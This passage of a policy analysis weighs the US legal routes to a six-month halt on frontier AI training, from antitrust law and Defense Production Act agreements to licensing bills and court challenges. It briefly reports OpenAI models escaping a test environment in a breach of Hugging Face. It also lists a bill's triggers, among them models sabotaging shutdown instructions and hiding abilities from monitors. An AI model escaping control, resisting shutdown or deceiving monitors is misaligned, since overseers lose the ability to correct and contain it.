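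| Reason for stopping the activity | Others needed its workers and supplies | The activity itself is dangerous |

The last two rows matter most. The board closed gold mines in 1942 only because copper was scarce, not because anyone thought gold mining was dangerous. The case for halting AI training would be just as strong if chips were free and unlimited. L-208 is therefore good authority for closing one industry to supply another, but weaker authority for closing an industry because of what it produces.

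*Central Eureka* also gives the government only limited support. The owners were seeking money thirteen years after the order ended, and the justices relied heavily on the fact that the country had been at war. AI companies would sue at once to stop an order, and they would point out that Congress has since narrowed the powers it gave presidents in 1950. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress let the Act's powers to requisition property and to control prices and wages expire in 1953. But Congress kept the allocation power, so the companies could use this history only to argue for reading that power narrowly.

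### Why an agreement to stop is risky

If the companies all agreed to stop training, the government would not need to order them to. But the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and judges usually find agreements to limit output illegal without considering whether they had good effects. Customers who win such a case recover three times their losses.

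An agreement to slow down research can also violate antitrust law. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay the development and installation of pollution controls. The companies settled and accepted a court order barring such agreements. A good motive may not be a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider the argument, because the Sherman Act is based on the premise that competition is good and leaves exceptions to Congress.

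A laboratory that decides on its own to stop training doesn't break antitrust law, and neither do several laboratories that stop because the government orders each of them to. Competitors can normally share safety research too. According to *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026), OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that OpenAI had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. The antitrust risk arises when one company promises to hold back if the others do, which is the promise each company wants from its rivals.

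By the weekend after Amodei's essay, four consumers were suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over an alleged agreement to slow development (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026). The complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Sam Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs argue that the agreement would give paying subscribers less for their money (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

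The complaint seems to lack evidence of an agreement. Executives who praise each other's essays have not necessarily agreed to do anything, and OpenAI kept releasing models. But a real pause, with dates and limits in writing, would supply that evidence.

### How a section 708 agreement protects the companies

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers a way round the problem. It sets out how the government can sponsor what it calls a voluntary agreement:

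1. The president finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence or to preparedness for it. Senior officials to whom he delegates the power may then consult the companies, with the Attorney General's approval.
2. The companies negotiate in meetings that a federal official chairs. The government gives notice of the meetings, keeps a full record and sends it to the antitrust authorities.
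3. The sponsoring official certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary. The Attorney General, after consulting the head of the Federal Trade Commission, must find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose, and that it could not reasonably be achieved with no agreement at all.
4. The antitrust authorities monitor what the companies do. The agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it.

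A company that follows these rules has a defence to civil and criminal antitrust cases under federal law and similar state laws. The defence covers the negotiations as well as the agreement. The company has to prove that it acted within the agreement's terms, and it loses the defence if an opponent shows that its purpose was to break antitrust law. In an emergency, section 708 also gives the company a defence against customers who sue for breach of contract because of the agreement. Section 708 does not protect the company from European competition authorities, who could investigate the same pause.

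The government used section 708 during the COVID-19 pandemic to stop medical suppliers from bidding against each other for scarce goods. Trump delegated the power in late March 2020. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) published a draft agreement and held a public meeting in May, and the agreement took effect on 17 August. It let manufacturers and distributors share information about supply and demand, and coordinate where protective equipment, test kits and drugs went, under more detailed plans that FEMA approved.

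This took almost five months in a national emergency, and the same delay would take up most of a six-month halt. In the meantime, officials used a faster but weaker tool. In April 2020 the Justice Department told several medical distributors working with FEMA, by letter, that it did not intend to challenge their cooperation. A similar letter could reassure AI companies within days, but it would not stop private plaintiffs like the four consumers from suing.

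The pandemic agreement was designed to get more goods to the people who needed them, and so were the long-standing agreements under which shipping companies promise vessels to the military. An agreement to halt training would do the opposite, and opponents would say that it does not "help provide for the national defense", as section 708 requires. But the section does not require an agreement to raise output, and the companies would be joining voluntarily. An agreement therefore has better legal prospects than an order, because a judge would have much less reason to reject an agreement that the president, the Attorney General and the companies all supported than an order the companies were fighting.

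### The waiver the administration refused

The companies wanted something broader. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, they asked both Congress and federal regulators for a wide exemption from antitrust liability that would let them slow down together. In the headline, the administration calls the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt by the leading companies to keep competitors out.

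On 13 September, David Sacks, the former White House AI czar who still chaired the president's council of science advisers, wrote on X that if the companies did not want to build superintelligence, the easiest way was to "agree not to build it". He told them to stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and to stop asking for an approval process that would replace product liability. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the post.

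Following Sacks's advice could expose AI companies to antitrust liability. Each company may decide alone not to build superintelligence, but the Sherman Act forbids them to "agree not to build it", and his post would be no defence in court. An adviser cannot grant or refuse immunity. Only Congress can pass a general exemption, but section 708 of the Defense Production Act already lets the executive approve a particular agreement without a new law.

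Many people share his suspicion of the companies, including people who want stricter control of AI. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse and proposes a different structure for safety talks. A joint pause could benefit the leading companies, which would keep selling their existing models while nobody caught up. Section 708 handles this problem better than a blanket exemption would, because the government runs the meetings and the Attorney General has to look for a less harmful alternative. However, it depends on the Attorney General being willing to refuse the companies.

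The September refusal would matter little to a president who had decided on a halt, because the same administration could start a section 708 process the next day. But it could not make every company sign the resulting agreement.

### One company outside the agreement

Hoffman (2026), in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, writes that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, does not want to take part in an "AI OPEC". OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, limits its members' production to support prices, and a producer outside the group can gain by pumping more. A company outside an AI agreement would gain customers and staff in the same way, and it could also change what the others had agreed to.

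Suppose four companies the size of Larkfield each use 55,000 chips for frontier development, and three of them stop. The industry's frontier computing falls by three quarters, but the most capable model may still improve as fast as before if the fourth company was in or near the lead. The other three can now rent their 165,000 chips to outside customers, including the fourth company, which could then train with four times as many chips as it had before the agreement.

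The three companies could promise not to sell to the fourth. But a joint refusal by competitors to deal with a rival is a group boycott, which is often illegal in its own right. The section 708 defence covers only conduct within the scope of the approved agreement, so the government would have to approve the boycott explicitly, and the Attorney General would have to find that nothing milder would work. Even then, the fourth company would have its own 55,000 chips.

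Section 708 does not stop a company from leaving a voluntary agreement, and the members would not stay long. If a rival pulled ahead, a chief executive would have to explain to the board why the company was still taking part.

The president could instead combine the two methods, with an agreement for the companies that consent and an allocation order for the one that does not. The government would then face one opponent in court instead of four. Its legal argument would be no stronger, though it could tell the judge that most of the industry had accepted the same limits voluntarily. The threat of an order might also persuade the last company to agree. Baker observed that "the availability of potential authority" can sometimes get results without anyone invoking the law. Such a threat works only while the Act is in force and the company believes that the order might survive in court.

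## Would a licensing law supply the missing power?

Courts would probably strike down a halt ordered under the Defense Production Act, because Congress wrote that law to steer production and a judge would have to stretch it to cover a ban on research. Congress could solve this problem by requiring a licence to train frontier models.

Under an emergency order, a company is free to train until the government finds a law that forbids it. A licensing law would instead require permission from the start, and officials could stop the company by suspending that permission. The company could still sue, but it would have to show that officials broke the licensing statute. The president would also have clear authority from Congress, the strongest of the three positions Justice Jackson described in the steel case.

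Licensing would also get much of the preparation done before talks opened. The regulator would already have a list of companies, their applications describing planned training runs, and inspectors with a right of entry. After a sudden emergency order, officials would have to assemble all of this while the companies challenged the order in court.

The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies act, normally requires a regulator to give a company written notice and a chance to correct the problem before suspending its licence. The Act makes exceptions for wilful violations and for cases where public health, interest or safety requires faster action. Whether a government could use a licensing law to halt AI development also depends on the grounds for suspension in the licensing statute.

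### How regulators stop reactors, aircraft and drug trials

A company in the United States needs a licence to run a nuclear reactor, even one built only for research. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, and the plant did not restart until 1989. The commission also stopped granting operating licences to any new plant after the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, while it worked out what had gone wrong. It issued no new full-power licence until August 1980. Most existing plants kept producing electricity, much as AI companies would keep serving customers during a halt in training.

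Aircraft makers need a type certificate, which is the government's approval of a design. The Federal Aviation Administration suspended the DC-10's certificate in June 1979, after a crash in Chicago killed 273 people, and restored it five weeks later. After two crashes abroad, it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for twenty months from March 2019. But Boeing could still build the aircraft, and had about 400 in storage when it stopped production in January 2020. An AI law that licensed only the release of models would likewise let laboratories keep building them. This would be a bigger problem for AI, because a laboratory can use an unreleased model to help develop the next one, whereas Boeing got no use out of a parked aircraft.

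Drug regulation starts earlier in development. Before a company first tests a new drug on people, it has to send its plans to the Food and Drug Administration and wait 30 days. The agency can also stop a trial at any point with a clinical hold. AstraZeneca paused the trials of its COVID-19 vaccine in September 2020 after a participant fell ill. British regulators let the British trial resume within days, but the American trial stayed on hold for about six weeks. A similar AI law would require developers to get permission before starting a large training run.

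These regulators all acted because the plant, aircraft or drug might hurt someone. A government that wanted to stop training for the sake of negotiations would need a ground unrelated to any fault in a company's model.

### The wartime clause in the nuclear law

Under section 108 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, once Congress has declared a war or a national emergency, the commission may suspend any licence if it judges this "necessary to the common defense and security". It may do so even if nothing is wrong with the plant and the owner has broken no rule. The commission may also take back nuclear material or order that a plant be operated. The government must pay for damage caused by those two measures, but the section provides no compensation for a suspension.

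The trigger is hard to meet because Congress has to declare the war or national emergency. Presidents declared the emergencies now in force under the National Emergencies Act, and Congress last declared war in 1942. If lawmakers copied section 108 word for word into an AI law, a president would have to wait for Congress to vote before suspending anything. A Congress willing to hold that vote could instead ban training for six months.

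A version suited to negotiations would need a different trigger. The president might certify to Congress that the United States was negotiating with a named government over limits on frontier training. The regulator would then suspend every licence to train above a set threshold for up to 180 days. Inference could continue. The suspension would end early if the talks did, and only Congress could extend it, just as only Congress can extend emergency import surcharges beyond 150 days under the Trade Act. Without a time limit, a president could keep nominal talks going for years to restrict an industry.

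A one-off ban would be quicker to write than a licensing system. But it would come without inspectors or records, and Congress would have to pass another one for the next round of talks.

### The bills of late 2026

Three broad bills on frontier AI were before Congress or in circulation at the start of December. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) find that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

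The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. They published an outline in November and, according to Targeted News Service, a discussion draft on 2 December. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies deployed them to customers or their own staff. The Commerce Secretary could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

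The draft also contains the provision closest to a power over training. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, could order companies to "specify" limits on how fast their models improve, or on the inputs to frontier development, and then stay within those limits. Computing power is the most important of those inputs. Hashim and colleagues call this the first bill to directly address pacing, and think it would in effect let the centre ban fully automated AI research.

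Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, a true licensing law, on 3 December. A company would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and outside verification organisations would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues describe the act as formalising what the Trump administration already does.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and would set no binding federal safety standards. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the original on 23 July with four cosponsors, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. They took its core from the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft. Bullock (2026) called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed in *Congress Should Do Something*, but thought that as written it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws. Trahan's November revision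 of the FRONTIER Act left room for stronger state laws. It also added recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *Policy can still work on short timelines*. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

The AI Kill Switch Act is narrower. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents it as a power to slow or shut down any system that "can cause catastrophic harm", but under the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security may give an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. These incidents include a model sabotaging an instruction to shut it down, hiding its abilities from a monitor, pursuing a goal nobody intended, or unintentionally killing at least ten people.

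The bill excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not cover the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI was testing its models when they broke out. The government could reply that the models had left the controlled environment, and that the bill defines red-teaming, one kind of testing, as taking place "in a controlled environment".

An order under the bill must be proportionate to the incident and can be directed only at the company concerned. The bill lists stopping inference, cutting off users and shutting the system down as possible actions, but the list is not exhaustive, so a determined official might also order the company to stop further training of the same model. The official could not use one company's incident to stop its competitors. A company that trained a frontier model without offering it to anyone would be outside the bill, which covers only companies that make such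 systems available to others and earn at least $500 million a year from them.

The bill's enforcement rules are better suited to a halt than its trigger is. Officials could demand documents, inspect sites and fine a company up to $20 million for each day it disobeyed an order. Fines could reach about $3.6 billion over six months, compared with a maximum fine of $10,000 under the Defense Production Act. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force while the department decided. The federal appeals court in Washington could then review the order.

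Anthropic has circulated a bill of its own. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) says a court could then stop the model for 45 days.

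Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that requiring officials to persuade a judge first could make it harder to keep a dangerous model off the market than it is today. That is plausible, since the Commerce Department needed only a letter in June. Anthropic, which received the letter, has an understandable interest in such a requirement.

| Measure | Training or only release? | What triggers it? | Who decides? | How soon? |
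|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Release, internal use and possibly training, through limits on growth and inputs | Serious and immediate danger for emergency orders; safety rules for the limits | Commerce Secretary and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Emergency orders almost at once; most other measures after 18 months |
| MONITOR Act | Release | Any release of an advanced model | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Once the regulator has set up its evaluations |
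| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Mainly release | A model judged dangerous | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Once the regulator has set up its evaluations |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Running models; training only on a generous reading | An incident that has already happened | Secretary of Homeland Security | Orders on enactment; shutdown rules within 90 days |
| Anthropic's draft | Release and use | Imminent risk of mass casualties or damage above $1 billion | A court | When the court agrees |

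### Would any of them allow a halt for negotiations?

Suppose one of these measures is already law when talks with China open in February. Larkfield, the fictional company, is halfway through a large training run. Its released models have caused no incidents, and evaluators consider the new one unremarkable so far.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could do nothing under the AI Kill Switch Act, and a judge applying Anthropic's draft would find no imminent risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would have no dangerous model to block. Under the MONITOR Act, officials might delay a decision on Larkfield's next application for approval, but Larkfield could still finish the run and use the new model for its own research.

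Using the SAFE AI Act's emergency power to halt every developer would go beyond its stated purpose. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the power as "targeted" authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, and most developers' models would not meet that description.

The SAFE AI Act's limits on growth are more promising. If the centre may limit the inputs to frontier development, it could set the permitted computing power for new training close to zero. Larkfield would answer that limiting a rate of growth implies allowing some growth, and that the word "specify" gives companies a part in choosing the number. It would also argue that the centre must act for safety, not diplomacy. The government could reply that the two overlap, because a successful agreement would reduce the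 danger from everyone's models. That argument is better than any available under present law, but a court might still reject it.

It would probably also come too late. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027 and the limits took effect with most of its other measures, the centre could not impose them until September 2028. The drafters could easily fix this by giving the limits the same early start as the emergency orders and adding a negotiation clause like the one described above. Nobody seems to have proposed such a clause, since the sponsors wrote the bill to deal with a dangerous model rather than a bargain between governments.

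Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a bill that goes much further than a halt. It would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The ban would need no trigger. Its effect on current training would depend on how officials defined superintelligence, since companies could keep improving models not yet classed as superintelligent. The ban would also weaken the US negotiating position in one respect, because negotiators could not offer to give up something that US law already prohibited.

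None of these measures is likely to pass quickly, and any that has not become law when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will control the next Congress, and some Republicans also want a stopping power. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in October that he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue". Senate negotiators have worked on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). This is evidence of support in both parties for a power to stop dangerous models, but not for a power to stop safe ones.

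### A voluntary accord and two state laws

For now, the federal government relies mainly on voluntary commitments. On 29 September, leading AI companies joined President Trump in signing a set of them, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the law firm Arnold & Porter discusses in *What's In A Name?* (2026). On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the parent of Elon Musk's AI business, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

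These auditors could help in a halt by confirming that a company had stopped training, if they had access to computing records. The list includes Musk's business, which did not join the other laboratories in METR's pilot. But the companies would hire their own inspectors, and the deadlines are for safety controls and create no duty to stop work. A president could ask the signatories to add a pause to their commitments, but that would be an agreement between competitors, with the same antitrust risk unless the government used section 708.

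California and New York have binding laws on frontier AI, but neither requires a licence. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report critical incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and is due to take effect in January 2027. Both laws focus on disasters, and FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes, in comparing them with the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that they count deaths or damage as catastrophic only if a single incident causes them. Neither law limits how fast a developer that meets these duties may train its models.

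California may go further. Hashim and colleagues report that in November the state unveiled proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside the laboratories. Such a law would matter a lot because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta are all headquartered there. But it would be poorly suited to diplomacy, because a governor does not negotiate with Beijing and a president could not promise a foreign government that California would keep an order in force.

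### The case against licensing

Large companies might benefit most from licensing. An established laboratory can afford lawyers, evaluators and months of waiting, while a newcomer may run out of money. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recalls that OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models before Washington turned against AI regulation. Many people were suspicious of OpenAI's position because licensing could favor large companies.

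Licensing can keep out new competitors, as it did in the airline industry. From 1938 to 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which companies could fly scheduled routes between American states, and it admitted no new major carriers. The board was supposed to consider whether the public needed another airline, so existing airlines could argue that it did not. Safety regulators consider only whether the aircraft and crew are fit to fly. An AI law could avoid the board's mistake by forbidding the regulator to consider the effect on competitors and by exempting small companies. The AI Kill Switch Act exempts small companies through its revenue test and by covering only systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop.

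A halt might even help newcomers. If the regulator suspended only licences for training above 10²⁶ FLOP, a smaller company could keep training models up to that limit while the leaders waited. The leaders would keep their customers and revenue, but their technical advantage would shrink.

Political abuse is the more serious worry. An official who can suspend a licence can punish a company for criticising the government or refusing a military contract, and can do so quietly by leaving an application unanswered. The risk is more than theoretical, since a federal judge found that the Pentagon's action against Anthropic in 2026 was illegal punishment for criticism.

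Supporters of licensing can point to the same events. The government restricted Anthropic's models without a licensing law, and developers now treat its permission as necessary under the unpublished framework that Conner questioned. A statute could at least require public criteria, written reasons, deadlines for decisions and court review. This argument is persuasive for the release of models, where the government already has an informal veto. It is weaker for training, because companies can now train models without permission and a licensing law would create a new means of pressure.

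The danger is smaller for a clause that suspends every training licence at once, since an official could not use it against one company alone. But the suspension would still hurt some companies more than others. If Larkfield had finished its new model the week before, it would lose little and could sell the model throughout the halt. A rival halfway through a training run would have an expensive, unfinished model and nothing new to sell. A licensing agency would know every company's training schedule, so the administration could choose a starting date that suited a company it favoured. The law could reduce this risk by tying the date to a public event such as the opening of talks, though the president would usually have some say in when the talks opened.

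## Would the courts let a halt stand?

Even if a judge accepts that some statute lets the president order a halt, a company can still argue that the order restricts free speech, takes property without payment, or lacks adequate reasons. The government will answer most of these claims by asking judges to trust its judgment on national security.

The company would first ask for a preliminary injunction, a court order that suspends a government action until the judge decides the case. To get one, it normally has to show that it will probably win, that waiting would do it irreparable harm, and that an injunction is fair to both sides and in the public interest. Suppose again that the president bans training above 10²⁶ FLOP for six months while talks proceed, but lets companies keep serving customers.

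### Is training a model a form of speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech. Will Rinehart, who wrote the AEI article on whether a pause would be constitutional, complained that campaigners for a pause had hardly considered how courts apply it to software. He quotes John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, a research group, who sees a "good (though untested) argument" that a company may train a large model on any data it obtained lawfully. Applied to a halt, the argument needs four premises:

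1. Computer code is speech, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.
2. Training a model is a use of code and information, so it is speech too.
3. A ban on training stops that speech in advance, which lawyers call a prior restraint.
4. Courts allow a prior restraint only to prevent direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation.

Rinehart supports the first premise with two cases about encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program, but export rules required him to get a licence first. A federal judge held in 1996 that his source code, the text a programmer writes, was speech. A panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed in 1999, by two votes to one. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held the same about source code that a law professor wanted to put on his website.

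*Bernstein* is a weaker precedent than Rinehart suggests. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the 1999 opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its encryption rules before the rehearing. The opinion also did not cover object code, the version of a program that a machine runs and people do not normally read. Mark and Scher think a model's weights resemble object code and are probably unprotected. They expect courts to protect the training algorithms that engineers write and discuss.

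It is harder to show that running the code is speech. Bernstein and Junger wanted other people to read their programs. Under a halt, engineers at Larkfield, the fictional company, could still write, publish and debate training code, but could not run it above a certain scale. Since *Bernstein*, courts have often upheld restrictions on software because of what it does. Mark and Scher cite cases involving a programme that told investors when to trade and an engineer prosecuted for exporting nuclear reactor simulation software.

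A case that newspapers won might help the companies more. Minnesota taxed the ink and paper that publishers used but exempted the first $100,000 worth each year, so only the largest papers paid. The Supreme Court struck down the tax in 1983, even though the tax did not regulate what the papers printed. Chips are to a model roughly what ink and paper are to a newspaper, and a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would also affect only a few large companies. The government would reply that Minnesota had no reason except revenue for singling out the press, whereas very large training runs produce the models it is worried about.

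A judge would therefore probably treat the halt as a limit on conduct that has some effect on speech. The government would then need an important interest unrelated to suppressing anyone's message, and could not restrict much more speech than that interest requires. Courts have accepted highway safety and energy conservation as important enough. The order would apply according to a count of arithmetic operations, regardless of the content of a model's output, which helps the government a lot. The halt would probably survive this test, but an order aimed at models that express particular political opinions would not.

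### From the hydrogen bomb to a training licence

The companies would have a much better chance if a judge accepted that a halt is a prior restraint. The government obtained its best-known prior restraint for national security in March 1979, when a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case in September after a newspaper printed much the same information, so no higher court ruled on the injunction.

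In that case the government could point to decades of evidence of what a hydrogen bomb does. Mark and Scher observed in 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. The breach of Hugging Face's computer systems has since given officials a real incident to cite, but nobody died. Officials could hardly prove that the particular run they were stopping would surely cause a disaster.

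For this reason Mark and Scher prefer licensing to a ban. They assume the worst case for the government, in which the First Amendment covers AI development. Even then, a licence differs from a ban because a company can get one by meeting known standards. Courts accept licensing of protected expression if the standards are clear, officials decide promptly, a judge can review the decision, and the government has to justify a refusal. An AI licensing law could include all four safeguards, so courts would probably uphold it. Mark and Scher warn that an outright moratorium would come dangerously close to the kind of restraint used against *The Progressive*.

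That reasoning is sound for ordinary licences, but it does little to support a clause that suspends every training licence during talks. Larkfield could not get its licence back by making its model safer, because the suspension would depend on diplomats. The government would have to defend the suspension as a neutral limit on computing, and would cite its fixed end date as evidence that it went no further than necessary.

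Courts would be far more likely to strike down restrictions on what researchers may publish or tell each other than a limit on computing. Barnett's proposal to restrict research that makes models more capable might require such restrictions. A six-month order would be easier to defend if it limited only computing.

### Would the government have to pay?

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to compensate owners when it takes their property. A regulation can count as a taking even if officials never touch the property, though the owners of the gold mines closed in 1942 lost that argument in *Central Eureka*.

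The leading modern case on temporary bans is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). To protect Lake Tahoe's water, a planning agency banned nearly all building on sensitive land around the lake for 32 months while it wrote a land-use plan. Owners who had bought plots for houses argued that a total ban on using land is automatically a taking, however short. The Supreme Court disagreed, 6–3. It reasoned that land keeps its value to a buyer who expects the ban to end, and that planners would rush their work if every delay cost money. But the majority said that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve special scepticism.

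A six-month halt is well below that mark. But unlike a lakeside plot, chips wear out and go out of date. If Larkfield expects to use its chips for five years, six months is a tenth of their working life. An unfinished model may lose most of its value if another developer releases a better one during the halt.

Courts decide case by case, weighing three factors from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). New York had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower on top of it. The owner lost, partly because it could still run the station profitably.

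**Economic loss.** At $3 per chip per hour, six months' use of the 55,000 chips that Larkfield devotes to frontier development is worth about $720 million. If the order lets Larkfield rent those chips to customers and it finds customers for half of them, the loss falls to about $360 million. Courts compare the loss with the value of the whole property, and Larkfield would still have its existing models, its customers and the income from its other 45,000 chips.

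**Investors' expectations.** No law limited training when Larkfield's investors paid for chips to train new models, which favours the company. Government lawyers would answer that anyone who invested after the summer of 2026 had read the industry's own leaders asking for the means to slow down.

**The character of the government's action.** Judges are more sympathetic to an owner when officials occupy property or single out one person to bear a public burden. A halt would do neither, since it would apply to every frontier developer and would not involve occupying their buildings.

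Larkfield would probably lose on these factors if the halt ended on time. Each renewal would improve its case, particularly after a year.

A takings claim could not stop the halt in any event. In *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), the Supreme Court explained that owners generally cannot get an injunction against a taking when they can sue for compensation afterwards, as companies can when the federal government takes their property. If four companies of Larkfield's size won the full rental value of their idle chips, the bill would be about $2.9 billion, which the federal government could afford for an agreement it badly wanted.

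### Two halts that judges blocked

Officials would also have to justify a halt. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside an agency's decision as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave reasons that do not fit the evidence. Congress exempted export control decisions from such review, but a halt needs authority from another statute. The Act does not cover orders the president issues personally, so a company would sue the department that enforced the halt.

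In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico and killed 11 workers. On 28 May the Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, ordered a six-month halt to drilling new wells in water deeper than 500 feet, which idled 33 rigs. Companies that supplied the rigs, led by Hornbeck Offshore Services, sued. On 22 June Judge Martin Feldman blocked the moratorium in *Hornbeck v. Salazar*.

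Feldman accepted that the disaster was terrible, but objected that the department had not explained why the failure of one rig made all 33 dangerous, or why it had chosen 500 feet as the cutoff. The department's report also gave the impression that outside engineers had endorsed the moratorium. The engineers had reviewed the report's safety recommendations, but several said publicly that they opposed a blanket ban.

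An appeals court refused to suspend the injunction on 8 July. Four days later Salazar withdrew the moratorium and issued another with a fuller explanation. The new one defined the banned drilling by the rigs' safety equipment instead of water depth. He lifted it on 12 October, seven weeks early, but officials approved no new wells of the banned kind until the end of February 2011. Little drilling had restarted under the injunction, because companies expected a new ban and still needed permits. AI companies, by contrast, need no permit and could resume a saved training run within days.

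The second halt relied on national security. On 22 December 2025 the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management suspended work on five offshore wind farms for 90 days. Mondaq's *Court Lifts Stop Work Orders for Three Paused Offshore Wind Projects* reports that the Interior Department cited interference with radar, which the Pentagon had described in a new classified report. All five developers sued and had injunctions by 2 February, according to Jones Day's *Offshore Wind Projects Find Success in U.S. Courts* (2026). Troutman Pepper Locke's *Five for Five* (2026) reports that four judges in three jurisdictions issued them, so one sympathetic judge does not explain the result.

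Justice Department lawyers had argued that security outweighed the wind developers' financial losses, the National Law Review reports. The judges had reason to doubt this argument. The developers had discussed their plans with the Pentagon for years, according to the National Wildlife Federation. The government also let finished turbines keep running at Vineyard Wind, off Massachusetts, while it stopped construction there, even though turbines disturb radar when their blades are turning.

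JURIST's *US judge allows wind-power project off New York coast to progress* (2026) quotes Judge Royce Lamberth, who noted that every court to consider the matter had found delay to be irreparable harm, because the wind developers would lose the specialised ships they had booked. An AI company would argue that a halt would lose it researchers and a lead it could not recover. The government could fairly reply that a halt would hold back the company's American rivals too.

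A department planning an AI halt would have better evidence than there was for the wind orders, including a real breach and assessors' reports from inside the companies. It would still need to explain why it chose 10²⁶ FLOP and six months, and why it was stopping developers with clean records. Anthropic's lawyers would cite METR's finding that growth in training compute did not explain the company's acceleration, and ask why the order restricted training compute. The department could truthfully answer that training runs are easier to verify in an agreement with China, which would be reasonable if the statute allows officials to consider diplomacy.

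### How far do judges trust the government on security?

The most recent rulings on this come from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, and they conflict. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth relied on two statutes when he designated the company a supply chain risk in March 2026 over its limits on military use. Challenges under one must go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic brought its other challenge before Judge Rita Lin in California.

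Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). She accepted that the government deserves deference on national security, then examined whether officials believed their own explanation. They relied solely on a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it defended. The Pentagon first claimed that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a military operation, but dropped the claim once it was clear that the company had no such access. The day after Hegseth completed the designation, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the memorandum, emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract. Lin concluded that the security rationale was a pretext for punishing criticism.

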